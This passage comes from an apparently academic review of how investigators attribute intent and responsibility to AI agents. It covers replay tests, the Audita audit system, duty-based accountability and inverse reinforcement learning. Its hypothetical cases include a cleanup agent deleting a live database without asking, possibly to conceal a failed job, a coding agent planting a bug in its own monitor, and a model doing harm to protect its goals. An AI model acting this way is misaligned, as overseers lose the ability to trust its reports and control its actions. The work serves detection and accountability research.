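Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, try to separate such reflexes from behaviour that depends on beliefs. A dog that whines at the door to be let out, then plays in the garden, may be deceiving its owner about needing the toilet, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, the simpler explanation gains support. The researchers recommend testing language models the same way, by putting a model in closely related situations, varying what it has reason to believe, and measuring how its actions change.

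More recent work starts from suspicious actions and looks for the motive. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues consider a coding agent caught putting a bug in the code that monitors it. The agent may have been confused or made a mistake, even though the bug looks like sabotage. *Model Incrimination* supplies six simulated environments in which models do worrying things, so that investigators can practise finding out why. Its procedure begins by listing the possible explanations, which is better than starting with a test for one suspected intention, because a result can easily fit an explanation that nobody had considered, as the C-4 trial shows.

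### Scoring behaviour under uncertainty

*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* takes a different route and scores how well an agent's behaviour served an event. It represents the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Software computes the highest and lowest chance of the event that any reasonable policy could achieve, and compares them with the agent's own:

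```
scope of agency      =  Pmax - Pmin
intention quotient   =  (P - Pmin) / (Pmax - Pmin)
```

P is the chance of the event under the agent's policy. A quotient of 1 means the agent did everything it could to bring the event about, and 0 means it did everything it could to avoid the event. The scope of agency measures how much the agent's choices could affect the chance of the event. For a whole episode, the method averages both measures over the states the agent passed through. The average for the quotient gives more weight to states where the agent had more influence.

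In the worked example, a simulated car hits a pedestrian at a crossing. The road is slippery, and a parked truck blocks the view. The model has about 120,000 states. To keep the comparison fair, it leaves out policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. The investigators require a scope of at least 0.5 before drawing any conclusion. A quotient of 0.75 or more then counts as evidence of intentional behaviour, and 0.25 or less as evidence against it.

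In the recorded collision, the car's quotient was 0.73 but its scope was only 0.18. On that road, almost any driver might have hit the pedestrian. The method therefore generates similar episodes by varying the slipperiness, the pedestrian's caution and whether the truck is there, and adds them five at a time. The original and 20 variations together were enough for a verdict against this car. The same procedure gave different results for two other driving programs:

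| Driving program | Episodes examined | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intentional behaviour |
| Second | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | No conclusion |
| Third | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence of non-intentional behaviour |

The three had been hard to tell apart in the original episode. The method can also end without an answer, as it did for the second program after reaching the limit of 100 episodes. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) keeps this limit in a later version of the method.

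"Intention" is a strong word for what the quotient measures. A car that speeds in order to arrive early may do nearly everything that a car trying to hit pedestrians would do. The lost database is a clearer example. If deleting the folder was the option most likely to lose the customer data at 22:07, all three cleaners have a quotient of 1 for that decision, including the one that thought the folder was a cache. If the chance of loss was 0.9 from deleting and zero from asking, the scope is 0.9, so the method would find evidence that all three were trying to lose the data, even though none of them was.

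Varying the circumstances would help distinguish the cleaners' intentions. If the disk had already had plenty of free space, only the hiding cleaner would have had a reason to delete the folder. But the paper says it can offer only incomplete evidence of intention, partly because a policy does not show what the agent believed.

### Where the beliefs and options come from

All these methods need information that the event log does not contain. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definitions need the agent's probabilities, utilities and options. Ward and colleagues' behavioural test does not need the utilities, but it assumes that the investigator and the agent represent the situation in the same way. The quotient requires an accurate model of the surroundings, the agent's complete policy and a list of reasonable alternatives. In the lost database example, the result depended entirely on the numbers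 0.9, 0.02, 5 and 4, which were invented. An investigator who guessed these numbers would get a result that looked precise but was still a guess.

Some agents may lack the beliefs that intention requires. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) discusses agents that learn from rewards which action to take in each state, without learning to predict what the action will do. It uses the legal scholar Antony Duff's definition, under which someone acts with an intention if they want a result, believe the action might produce it, and act because of that belief. Reward can stand in for wanting the result, but an agent that makes no predictions may have no belief about whether its action can produce it.

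Smith and colleagues, writing about language models, say that knowing two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions helps to predict the third. An observer can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety and infer its beliefs from its actions, but a language model's desires and beliefs are both uncertain. The model's beliefs also shift with the wording of the prompt, and it may treat a described situation as role-play.

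Supporters can reply that investigators can measure some of these inputs. The options are the easiest, since the program around the model holds the list of tools and permissions. Preferences are harder, but Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, estimated them for one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They asked it repeatedly which of two goals would be worse to lose, and which of two harmful acts was more severe. From the answers they gave each goal and each harm a position on a scale, such that

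```
P(losing goal i is worse than losing goal j)  =  1 / (1 + e^-(u_i - u_j))
```

where u is a goal's position. The scales reproduced the direction of 99% of the comparisons between goals and 98% of those between harms. Jaipersaud and Creager then made the model choose between giving up a goal and doing harm to keep it. Adding the effects of the two positions explained more than half of the variation in choices that they had held back from the fitting. So the model's preferences were fairly orderly, though a good deal of its behaviour remained unexplained.

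They also found that a one-word choice almost perfectly predicted the model's next tool call. In longer simulated tasks, where the model had to discover the conflict by reading a mailbox, it rarely did harm, mostly because it never reached a decision rather than because it refused. An investigator who took harmless behaviour as a sign of good preferences would have misread those runs.

Beliefs are the best candidates for replay, in which an investigator runs the recorded episode again with one thing changed. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) estimates what an agent would have reported to its user if the user had worded the instruction differently and nothing else had changed. "Intent" there means the user's instruction, but an investigator could change other things in the same way. Two such tests would be enough to tell the three cleaners apart, if they behaved as their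 descriptions suggest. If the folder were clearly labelled as holding the live customer database, the mistaken cleaner would leave it alone and the one that accepted the loss would still delete it. If 200 GB were already free and the planner's request were withdrawn, only the hiding cleaner would delete the folder.

Neither change reveals to the cleaner that anyone suspects it, which avoids part of the difficulty with the C-4 trial. The investigator would have to repeat each replay many times, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. The investigator would also need the same version of the model and everything it had read before 22:07. Even then, the replays would show only how often the cleaner deletes the folder under each set of conditions. If it did so in 70 of 100 replays with no need for space, the company would have good reason not to run it the next evening.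 The company would have weaker grounds for saying why the cleaner deleted the folder that night, since in the other 30 replays the same program, given the same information, left the folder alone.

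## The view that duties settle responsibility

Defenders of the duty view think it is better to ask whether the cleaner broke a rule than why it deleted the folder that night. Most outcomes have many causes, most of them innocent. In the case of the lost database, the planner's request and the two deletions each have a degree of responsibility of 1, but few people would blame the planner for asking for disk space. On this view, a breached duty separates a culprit from a mere cause. The company can write down the agents' duties in advance, and anyone can later check the log against them without working out what an agent believed or wanted.

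Duties also settle which omissions count as failures, and a causal model cannot do this on its own. If nobody tested the newer backups or copied the database to a laptop, but only the testing was someone's job, then only the missing test is a failure.

### Accepted roles

In an agent organisation, designers divide a common goal into tasks and attach the tasks to roles, which agents then take on. A set of norms issues obligations to the agents at the right times. Baldoni, Baroglio and Micalizio, in *Accountability, Responsibility and Robustness in Agent Organizations*, argue that obligations are not enough. An agent may ignore an obligation that conflicts with its own goals if it can live with the penalty. If it fails for reasons beyond its control, some systems simply issue the same obligation again. Baldoni and colleagues therefore add two kinds of statement, which the agents make themselves:

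```
R(x, q)         agent x accepts responsibility for q
A(x, y, r, u)   once r holds, agent x owes agent y an account of u
```

An agent x that takes responsibility for q accepts that it can bring about q, either directly or through another agent it can influence. If x is accountable to y for u, then y may ask about u and x must answer. Agent x does not have to achieve u, but if u becomes impossible, x must disclose the event that made it so. Designers can then check that every accountable agent has accepted a matching responsibility.

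Suppose the backup agent had accepted responsibility for keeping a usable copy of the database and had to account for this to the planner every morning. An account of success consists of recorded facts that prove it. If the agent had never tested its copies, it could not have supplied those facts, and the company might have learned that the newer copies were corrupt while it still had the old one.

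The account also has to reach an agent that can use it. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues describe a cash machine in *Is Explanation the Real Key Factor for Innovation?* in which one agent takes the customer's input and another converts it into a number. If the customer types "one hundred", the second agent can report only that it found a letter where it needed a digit. The first agent took the text from the customer, so it can ask the customer to try again.

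Accepting a role makes clear in advance who has to answer for what, but Baldoni and colleagues point out that it is only a declaration and does not verify that the agent behaves correctly.

### The power to prevent

Other researchers define responsibility by what agents could have done. Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information*, hold a group of agents responsible for an outcome if three conditions are met:

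- The outcome occurred.
- At some earlier point the group had a strategy that would have avoided the outcome whatever the other agents did.
- No smaller part of the group had such a strategy.

A group can be a single agent. A strategy is a rule for what to do in each situation, and it must prescribe the same action in any two situations that the agent cannot tell apart. Because of this requirement, agents are not blamed under the definition for failing to use knowledge they did not have.

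In their example, four community leaders visit a king. Two each have one poison pill, of 1 and 3 grams. The other two, who reach the wine later, each have one antidote pill, of 3 and 5 grams. Each gram of antidote neutralises a gram of poison, but a surplus of 4 grams of either substance is lethal. All four drop their pills into the wine, and the king dies of the surplus antidote. No leader alone could have guaranteed the king's survival. The two with the antidote could have done so together by using only the smaller pill, so they are one of four responsible groups.

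The backup agent could have saved the customer data on its own by keeping the old copy, if no other agent could delete that copy. It did not know that the newer copies were corrupt or that the live database was gone. Under this definition its ignorance does not excuse it, because keeping the old copy would have worked in every situation it could not tell apart from the actual one. The cleaner is also responsible if only the cleaner could delete the live folder. The planner is not responsible, because the cleaner might have deleted the folder without a request.

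In *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, Karimian, Khan and Lespérance define responsibility by whether a group could have avoided the outcome if all the other agents had kept to their strategies. If the cleaner's strategy was to delete the folder only on request, the planner becomes responsible under this definition, because it could have saved the data by not asking.

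Karimian and colleagues also define a combined responsibility, which requires both the power to prevent an outcome and an active contribution to it. For example, two killers each put half a lethal dose into a drink, a waiter serves it, and a guard who could have intervened does nothing. The waiter contributed but could not have prevented the murder attempt, because one of the killers would have served the drink instead. The guard could have prevented it but did not actively contribute. Here, only the two killers together meet both requirements. The backup agent also meets both.

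The combined definition sometimes leaves nobody responsible. In the variant where the company has no backups and the archiver asks to delete the same folder two minutes after the cleaner has deleted it, the cleaner caused the loss but could not have prevented it alone, and the archiver did not contribute. Together they could have prevented the loss, but the definition requires every member of a group to have contributed, so the pair does not qualify either.

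A more general problem is that some agents with the power to prevent an outcome had good reason not to use it. The backup agent could have kept the old copy only by disobeying its retention rule. Karimian and colleagues suggest that obligations could help rank bystanders by responsibility. If a child gets muddy at a daycare centre, a daycare worker who stood by is more responsible than the other bystanders because looking after the child is her job.

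In *Applying Strategic Reasoning for Accountability Ascription in Multiagent Teams*, Yazdanpanah, Stein and colleagues (2021) make task assignment part of the definition of accountability. A team is accountable for a failed task if it was assigned the task and then had a strategy for completing it. In their example, a vaccination project needs one team to deliver vaccine and another to inject it. If the injection team is to receive its task only once the vaccine arrives, and the vaccine never arrives, only the delivery team is accountable. If all six agents had been assigned the whole project at the start, all six would be accountable for both failures, at least in a weak sense that allows a team to include unnecessary members.

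The backup agent's responsibility therefore depends on how the company worded its task. If the task was to delete copies older than 30 days, the agent completed it, but if the task was to keep at least one usable copy, the agent failed when it could have succeeded.

### Audita

The most complete attempt to combine duties with causes is a preprint from Duke University. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, describe an audit system for groups of agents, including robots, whose makers, operators and insurers may all blame one another after an accident. Every message between agents has five parts. The cleaner's command might look like this:

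```
author      cleaner
content     delete /disk2/shop_tmp
citations   planner's request of 22:04
effect      the contents of /disk2/shop_tmp are gone
signature   made with the cleaner's private key
```

When the cleaner cites the request, it declares that the request is why it acted, which supplies the link missing from the four-line log. The effect is a change that the cleaner commits to and others can check. Audita therefore stores two of the agent's own statements about its action, but not its goal. Recipients sign for what they receive, and the system seals the record at regular intervals, so that an auditor can detect forged or missing messages.

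After somebody declares an outcome harmful, Audita goes through four steps:

1. A "production gate" keeps only messages that an unbroken chain of citations connects to the harm, and whose committed effects came about. A command that somebody blocked in time drops out here.
2. Audita grades the remaining messages with the 2015 Halpern-Pearl definition and a degree of responsibility. It also grades required actions that an agent failed to take.
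3. It replays the episode without each supposed cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a set amount.
4. It reports the duties that applied to each agent, any breach, the agent's degree of responsibility, and the severity of the harm.

Du and Chen take the report's four headings (duty, breach, causation and harm) from the law of negligence. An agent is culpable only if it breached a duty and was also a cause. If it breached a duty but made no difference to the outcome, Audita reports the breach and does not find the agent culpable for the harm.

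The gate suits robots whose commands have standard effects, but it could fail for the cleaner. Suppose the effect the cleaner had committed to was instead that the shop could still read every customer record. That did not happen, so on a literal reading the gate would discard the message that destroyed the data. To prevent this, the deletion tool could specify the effect instead of the cleaner.

Here is a possible verdict on the lost database:

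| Agent | Duty | Breach | Degree of responsibility | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | None that applied | No | 1 | Involved, not culpable |
| Cleaner | Ask a person before deleting any folder larger than 100 GB | Yes | 1 | Culpable |
| Backup agent | Delete copies older than 30 days | No | 1 | Involved, not culpable |

If the company had also required the backup agent to restore a newer copy successfully before deleting an old one, the backup agent would be culpable too, although the events and the degrees of responsibility would be the same. Du and Chen tested how often the choice of duties matters by changing only the standard and keeping the causal facts fixed. The finding on culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases. They conclude that a verdict must always be given with the standard used to reach it.

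### Tests on arithmetic and simulated accidents

In the first experiment, a team of language-model agents solved school arithmetic problems. A planner set up the work, three solvers produced answers, an aggregator combined them by a fixed rule, and a verifier checked the result. Du and Chen planted faults that are common in such teams and ran three sets of 480 cases. They measured each method's error as the total difference between the degrees of responsibility it assigned and the correct ones.

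| Method | Responsibility error |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge that reads the whole log | 0.589 |
| Changing one event at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley value, an agent's average contribution across groups | 0.223 |
| Audita with duties and the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita with duties, without the correct answers | 0.159 |

The version without access to the correct answers did no worse than the version that had them. They differ mainly on honest errors, where a solver follows all its duties but still gets the sum wrong. The version with the answers classifies these errors as breaches, but they are not breaches by Du and Chen's standard.

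That standard also limits what the experiment can prove. Du and Chen's "correct" degrees already take duties into account, so a method that ignores duties scores worse whenever an agent caused the outcome without breaking a rule. The drop from 0.408 to 0.159 shows that causing an outcome often did not coincide with breaching a duty in these teams, but it cannot show that breach is the right measure of responsibility. With the smallest of the three models tested, Audita did worse than the Shapley value, with an error of 0.111 against 0.041.

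The finding that blame is usually shared may also depend on which duty the aggregator was given. In 138 of the 145 harmful incidents, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible, though existing benchmarks would attribute them only to the solver. (Du and Chen put the share at 95–98% across the three sets, but their counts for one set, 43 of 47, come to 91%.) The aggregator counted as a cause because carrying out its duty would have prevented nearly all of these wrong answers.

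The second experiment used CulpaBench, Du and Chen's own collection of more than 1,000 simulated incidents in a robot facility, most of them based on patterns in 42 public accident records. Audita made no errors on any of the five main types, which include omissions and harms with two sufficient causes. Separate software worked out the right answers by rerunning the simulation, but it used the same definitions of cause and duty as Audita. The perfect score therefore shows that Audita applies these definitions correctly.

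In 300 simulated incidents, something in the environment caused the harm and no agent was involved. These cases are more informative because the right answer is hard to dispute. Audita blamed no agent, but language-model judges blamed one in every run, in all three formats Du and Chen used, even though the prompt explicitly offered "NONE" as an answer. A company that asked such a judge about a failure caused by a worn-out disk could expect it to blame an agent.

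Judges also had trouble when the agent at fault had failed to act. In 74 further incidents, a robot struck a maintenance worker because a supervisor had not sent the required order to halt. Every command the agents sent complied with their duties. Audita attributed fault only to the missing order. The judges blamed an innocent agent in 67–100% of runs unless the prompt listed the supervisor as a candidate.

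Du and Chen's sabotage tests provide a separate argument for duties. An attacker who controls the cleaner can have it destroy the database only if the planner sends an ordinary request. The planner's request is then a real cause of the loss, and even a perfect causal analysis will give it a score of 1. In all 600 trials, attacks of this kind made an innocent agent fully involved but not culpable, because it had broken no duty. Defenders of the causal view could reply that the attacker also scores 1, but they would still need a reason to treat the attacker and the innocent agent differently.

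### Assumptions and limits

Audita's guarantees depend on three assumptions:

- Investigators can rerun the agents exactly, with the same model, settings and random choices. If a provider hosts the model and its replies vary, replay gives only statistical evidence.
- Agents influence each other only through the recorded messages. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination elsewhere, Audita lost sight of 0.157 of the responsibility, though it did not blame anyone wrongly.
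- Nobody steals an agent's signing key. An agent may still use its own key for malicious messages.

The second assumption often fails for agents that share a computer. The cleaner and the backup agent never exchanged a message, but together they destroyed the data by changing files.

Without replay, Audita has no clear advantage. On the Who&When logs, which nobody can rerun, a reduced version identified the responsible agent in 40.8% of cases, compared with 41.3–51.1% for language-model judges. The exact calculation also slows as the number of candidate causes grows, from about one second with 8 to 62 seconds with 14. Du and Chen have not tried the system on physical robots or on software in commercial use, and it does not cover harm that builds up gradually rather than occurring at a definite moment.

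One limit would remain even if all the assumptions held. Du and Chen consider any standard of conduct that an auditor can check from an agent's own messages, its omissions and the information it received. Such a standard is sound if it passes all conduct that complies with the agent's duties. It is complete if it fails all conduct that caused harm by producing a wrong result. They prove that no such standard is both sound and complete if agents can make honest errors.

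Suppose the cleaner's duty was to check a folder's label before deleting it. It found the label "cache" and deleted the folder, which held the live database. A sound standard must pass this conduct because the cleaner did its duty, but a complete standard must catch it because the data was destroyed, so no standard can be both sound and complete. To catch every such error without condemning agents that got the right result, an auditor would have to know the right result, which for the arithmetic team means solving the problem again.

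This theorem concerns only whether an agent was right, so it does not support the claim that agents must record their intentions. If the cleaner had also recorded its belief that the folder was a cache, the auditor would have better evidence of an honest mistake but still could not tell from the record what the folder held.

The duty view supports part of that claim, because it also implies that a causal record is not enough to distinguish the cleaner from the planner. But a rule the company wrote beforehand can distinguish them without evidence of what either agent intended. A company that wants to know which agent failed to do what it was told should start by recording the duties, who accepted them, and what information each agent had.

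### Unforeseen conduct and deliberate breaches

An agent can breach a duty only if someone has thought to specify it. If the folder had held 90 GB, the rule about asking a person would not have applied, and the cleaner could have hidden its botched compression run without breaking any rule. Even with the larger folder, it could have asked, "May I delete /disk2/shop_tmp to free space?" A busy engineer might well have said yes. The cleaner would then have complied with its duty while using the approval to hide the botched run. Audita's guarantee that it never convicts an agent that follows the rules would protect this cleaner too.

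Defenders can answer by adding duties. If the company had required every agent to report failed jobs within an hour, the hiding cleaner would have been in breach two days before the deletion. Any log covering the compression run would show a failure and no report. This is a good answer because an auditor could find the breach without knowing the agent's motive. However, it works only for kinds of concealment that somebody anticipated. A general rule such as "do not mislead the company" would cover more, but to apply it an auditor would often have to know what the agent was trying to make people believe.

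Duties are least helpful when agents breach the same duty for different reasons. The mistaken cleaner, the cleaner that accepted the loss and the cleaner hiding a failed job all deleted the folder without asking, so Audita would return the same verdict for each. Karimian and colleagues say they will need to add goals and intentions to their account to distinguish intentional effects from accidental ones.

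Some deliberate breaches are also justified. Baldoni and colleagues note that breaking a norm can lead to an improvement, because the agent's explanation may reveal a fault in the system. A cleaner might delete a large folder without asking because the disk was about to fill up, the shop was about to stop taking orders, and nobody was on call. The company would then do better to change the rule than to replace the cleaner, but it would learn this only if the cleaner explained the deletion and the company had reason to believe the explanation.

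## Whether the same events can fit different intentions

The argument for recording intentions depends on the claim that two agents with different aims could produce identical event logs. One such pair of agents is enough to prove this, and the claim does not imply that every log fits every aim.

In the case of the lost database, the same four entries fit both a cleaner that accepted the loss and one that wanted the output gone to hide a botched compression run. The planner sent the same request at 22:04, before the cleaner did anything. Both cleaners then gave the same command for the same folder, and the storage service returned the same result because it receives the command but not the reason for it. At 02:00 the backup agent applied a rule about the age of copies, which has nothing to do with the cleaner. The restore at 06:31 failed in both cases because no usable copy existed.

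A more detailed log might not settle which aim the cleaner had. Suppose it also showed that the cleaner had opened the compression run's error report at 22:05. That would make concealment more likely, but a cleaner with the other aim might have opened the same report while looking for something to delete. Evidence can favour one aim without ruling out the other. That may be enough for a company deciding whether to run the cleaner again, but not for an investigator who has to say what the cleaner intended that night.

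### Knowing everything the agent would do

With unlimited data, an investigator would know the cleaner's policy, which is what it would do in every situation. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from a policy. A reward function assigns each action in each situation a number that represents how much the agent wants to take it.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that many reward functions fit any observed policy, even if the agent always makes the best choice. In the extreme case, every reward is zero, so all actions are equally good and any policy is optimal. They suggest choosing a reward function that most clearly separates the observed policy from worse ones. This rules out the zero function, but it does not prove that the agent wants what the chosen function rewards.

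Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, multiplying all the rewards by five doesn't change the order of the agent's preferences. Some of it disappears when we watch the agent in other conditions, such as when the disk has plenty of room. More data would therefore solve much of the problem if we could assume that agents always choose well.

### Three agents with one policy

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They are interested in people, whose choices depart from rationality in systematic ways, but their mathematics applies to any policy. They describe an agent by a reward function and a decision procedure that turns the reward function into a policy. The decision procedure includes all the agent's skill, biases and errors.

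Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any policy. The one-line proof is that, for any reward function, there is a decision procedure that ignores it and still produces the observed policy.

The paper also constructs three agents that nobody could tell apart by their behaviour. Suppose the cleaner's whole policy is to delete the folder when asked for space and otherwise leave it alone. The table gives each agent's rewards for deleting the folder and for leaving it alone.

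| Agent | When asked: delete, leave | When not asked: delete, leave | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Takes the highest reward |
| Perverse | -1, 0 | 0, -1 | Takes the lowest reward |
| Habitual | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Follows a fixed list of actions |

The competent, perverse and habitual agents all delete the folder when asked and leave it otherwise. The perverse agent wants the opposite of what the competent agent wants, but always does what is worst by its own standard. The habitual agent wants nothing. Observing them in more situations would not distinguish them, because the description of each agent can be extended to any new situation in the same way.

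A milder form of the same problem remains even after ruling out a perverse cleaner, which nobody seriously suspects. The cleaner may have cared about the customer data but served that aim badly because it mistook a database for a cache, or it may have cared less about the data, accepted the loss and pursued its aims efficiently. An investigator cannot infer the cleaner's priorities from the deletion without knowing how well it understood its surroundings.

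### Why simplicity does not select the right pair

An obvious objection is that the perverse agent is contrived and we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description.

If a reward function and a decision procedure together fit a policy, applying the procedure to the rewards computes that policy, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy itself. The three agents in the table are close to that minimum, because a few lines of code can build each of them from the policy. The correct pair can therefore be at most slightly simpler than these agents.

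Suppose we have the correct pair of reward function and decision procedure for an agent. If we negate the reward function and reverse the decision procedure to match, the policy stays the same and the program is barely longer, but the reward function now describes the opposite goal. We therefore cannot identify the correct pair by preferring shorter programs.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct account of a human being is considerably more complex than the three artificial ones, so a preference for simplicity would lead us to a wrong answer. The correct account would have to specify, for example, how far an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is less convincing for a small cleanup program. Its programmer may have written a goal and a search procedure, and these may be the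 shortest description of what it does. Even then, the correct pair would only be as simple as the artificial ones, so a preference for simplicity would not single it out.

The results also assume a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the correct pair has the shortest code, but they would have to know the correct pair first.

### Assuming competence

People judge each other's aims every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and hold that nobody can derive them from observation alone.

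If a program's code is readable, an inspector can check whether it searches for the best option or the worst. The assumption of competence is harder to justify for a language model, because rewarding behaviour in training does not separate the three agents in the table, which behave alike. Assuming that the cleaner is competent and not perverse carries little risk for the company, since a competent cleaner and a perverse one would do the same thing tomorrow. Assuming that it knew what was in the folder is riskier, because a mistaken cleaner and an indifferent one would behave differently if the folder had a clear label.

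Later work has concentrated on partial identifiability, the question of how much behaviour can reveal about the reward function under a stated assumption. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes the ambiguity that each kind of data leaves, instead of adding assumptions until only one answer remains. It notes that different kinds of data may each remove some of this ambiguity. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do the same for the three most common models of how an agent's choices reflect what it wants. These include one in which the agent always chooses the best option and one in which it chooses better options more often than worse ones.

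Skalse and Abate also consider what happens when the model is wrong, as they expect it always will be to some degree. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models led to large errors about what the agent wanted, and better models led to smaller ones. They also cite a result by Freedman and colleagues that a wrong list of the agent's options can sometimes be catastrophic. This could happen in the case of the lost database. If the disk also held old installation files, an investigator who assumed that the cleaner had found them might conclude that it preferred to delete the folder, when it may never have looked for anything else.

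Intentions are even harder to infer from events for language-model agents. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), the usual assumptions of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, are unlikely to hold for these agents. The paper also cites a 2025 proof that differences between an agent's internal picture of the world and the real world strictly limit what can be inferred about its goals from its behaviour.

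### How accurately people can infer goals

In practice, investigators usually compare a few suspected motives to see which best fits the events, rather than considering every possible reward function. Computer scientists call this goal recognition, and it can work very well.

Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, compared four language models with an older method on puzzles such as stacking blocks and delivering parcels by truck. Each puzzle came with a list of possible goals, about 14 on average, and some or all of an agent's actions. The older method uses landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. It gives each goal a score,

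```
score  =  landmarks seen so far / all landmarks for that goal
```

and names the goal with the highest score, or several if they tie. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those named.

| Method | Correct with 10% of actions | Correct with all actions | Goals named with 10% | Goals named with all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8% | 98.8% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 96.9% | 4.9 | 1.3 |
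| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% | 4.1 | 1.8 |

The fourth model, Qwen 3.5-9B, often returned no answer. With a complete log, the landmark method was almost always right. GPT-OSS-20B led when the log showed few actions, partly because it named nearly five goals at a time. GPT-4o barely improved when it saw more of the evidence. It also tended to favour whichever goal was listed first, so an investigator who gives a language model a list of motives should vary the order.

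These results support the view that investigators can work intentions out, but the puzzles are easier than most investigations. The true goal was always on the list, and the method cannot find a goal, such as concealment, that nobody has thought to list. Most of the goals in the puzzles also required different actions. Suppose the folder was the only thing on disk 2 large enough to free 200 GB. Deleting it would then be a landmark both for freeing the space and for getting rid of the botched output. Both goals would score 1, so the method would select both. That answer would count as correct under the benchmark's rule whichever cleaner had deleted the folder, but the company still wouldn't know which goal the cleaner had pursued.

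Starace and Soule (2025), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, came closer to the problem of the cleaner because they looked for values as well as goals. They had a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, play characters exploring a grid. Each character had one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine moral outlooks from the game Dungeons & Dragons, ranging from "lawful good" to "chaotic evil". They then trained separate networks to identify the motivation and the outlook from the character's actions. After filtering, they had 10,338 episodes, typically more than 100 steps long.

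The networks identified a character's motivation in 98–100% of cases but its moral outlook in only 34.0%, where guessing would achieve 11%. A character that wants wealth keeps picking up valuables, but helping a stranger looks the same whether the character acts out of duty, compassion or respect for the rules. Moral outlook was easier to identify from harmful behaviour. The network recognised 59.4% of chaotic evil characters, compared with 23.2% of lawful neutral ones.

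Part of the error may come from actors not playing their parts faithfully. In one of the paper's examples, a prison warden offers a chaotic evil character power over helpless prisoners, and the character reports the abuse to the authorities. An investigator could not be expected to infer from this that the character is evil. However, Starace and Soule had already removed episodes in which the characters strayed too far from their parts, which made the task easier.

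Without retraining, the networks' accuracy on characters played by three other language models fell sharply, to 59–64% for motivation and 11–22% for moral outlook. A company that had learned to read one cleaner's motives could therefore misread those of a replacement cleaner, and the output would not show the mistake.

### Changing the conditions

In a single episode, an agent may have little real choice, as in the simulated crash in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*. When the investigators added variations of the crash, increasing the number of episodes from 6 to 21, their estimate of how fully the car's driving served the collision rose only slightly, from 0.78 to 0.84. The average influence of the car's choices on the outcome rose more, from 0.33 to 0.50. The extra episodes were useful because they included situations in which the car's choice mattered.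 Even one such episode could distinguish driving programs that had looked the same in the original crash.

An investigator should therefore vary features that could affect the event. The paper distinguishes these, such as the car's speed, from features that could not affect it, such as pedestrians standing behind the car. Rerunning the event a hundred times with different pedestrians behind the car would add no information.

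An investigator can use replay to create the informative situations. Audita's replays test whether the loss would still have happened, but the same technique can test whether the cleaner would still have chosen to delete the folder. The surrounding program supplies all the text a language model reads, so the investigator can edit that text and run the cleaner on a copy of the disk. Each run can stop as soon as the cleaner has chosen.

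Suppose again that both cleaners value the free space at 5 and the risk to the customer data at -0.9, and that the hiding cleaner also values the disappearance of its output at 4. In the replay, disk 2 already has 400 GB free, and a routine instruction to check the disk replaces the planner's request. More space is now worth nothing to either of them:

```
                      delete              do nothing    choice
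accepted the loss     0 - 0.9     = -0.9       0        leaves the folder
hiding a failed job   0 - 0.9 + 4 =  3.1       0        deletes the folder
```

This separates the two cleaners, but a deletion in the replay would not prove concealment. A cleaner might delete the folder because it deletes every folder with "tmp" in its name, or because it clears away failed output without trying to hide the failure. Two more replays can test for these explanations. In one, the compression run succeeded. In the other, it failed, but the planner's job list already includes the failure, so deleting the output would conceal nothing.

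| Conditions | Accepted the loss | Hiding a failed job | Tidying up | Fixed habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes |
| Space free, job failed, nobody told | Leaves | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes |
| Space free, job succeeded | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Deletes |
| Space free, job failed and reported | Leaves | Leaves | Deletes | Deletes |

Each cleaner has its own pattern, but a real one would follow it less consistently, so the investigator would compare rates over many runs. If the cleaner deleted the folder in 41 of 50 runs when nobody knew about the failed job, and in 3 of 50 when the planner already knew, concealment would be by far the best of the four explanations.

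The replay with the reported failure is the least conclusive, because the cleaner also learns from it that somebody is keeping track of failed jobs. Ward and colleagues had the same difficulty with their C-4 trial. They add that a thorough test would have to check every smallest combination of outcomes that might explain the behaviour. That is infeasible, but an investigator can test the explanations that somebody has thought of.

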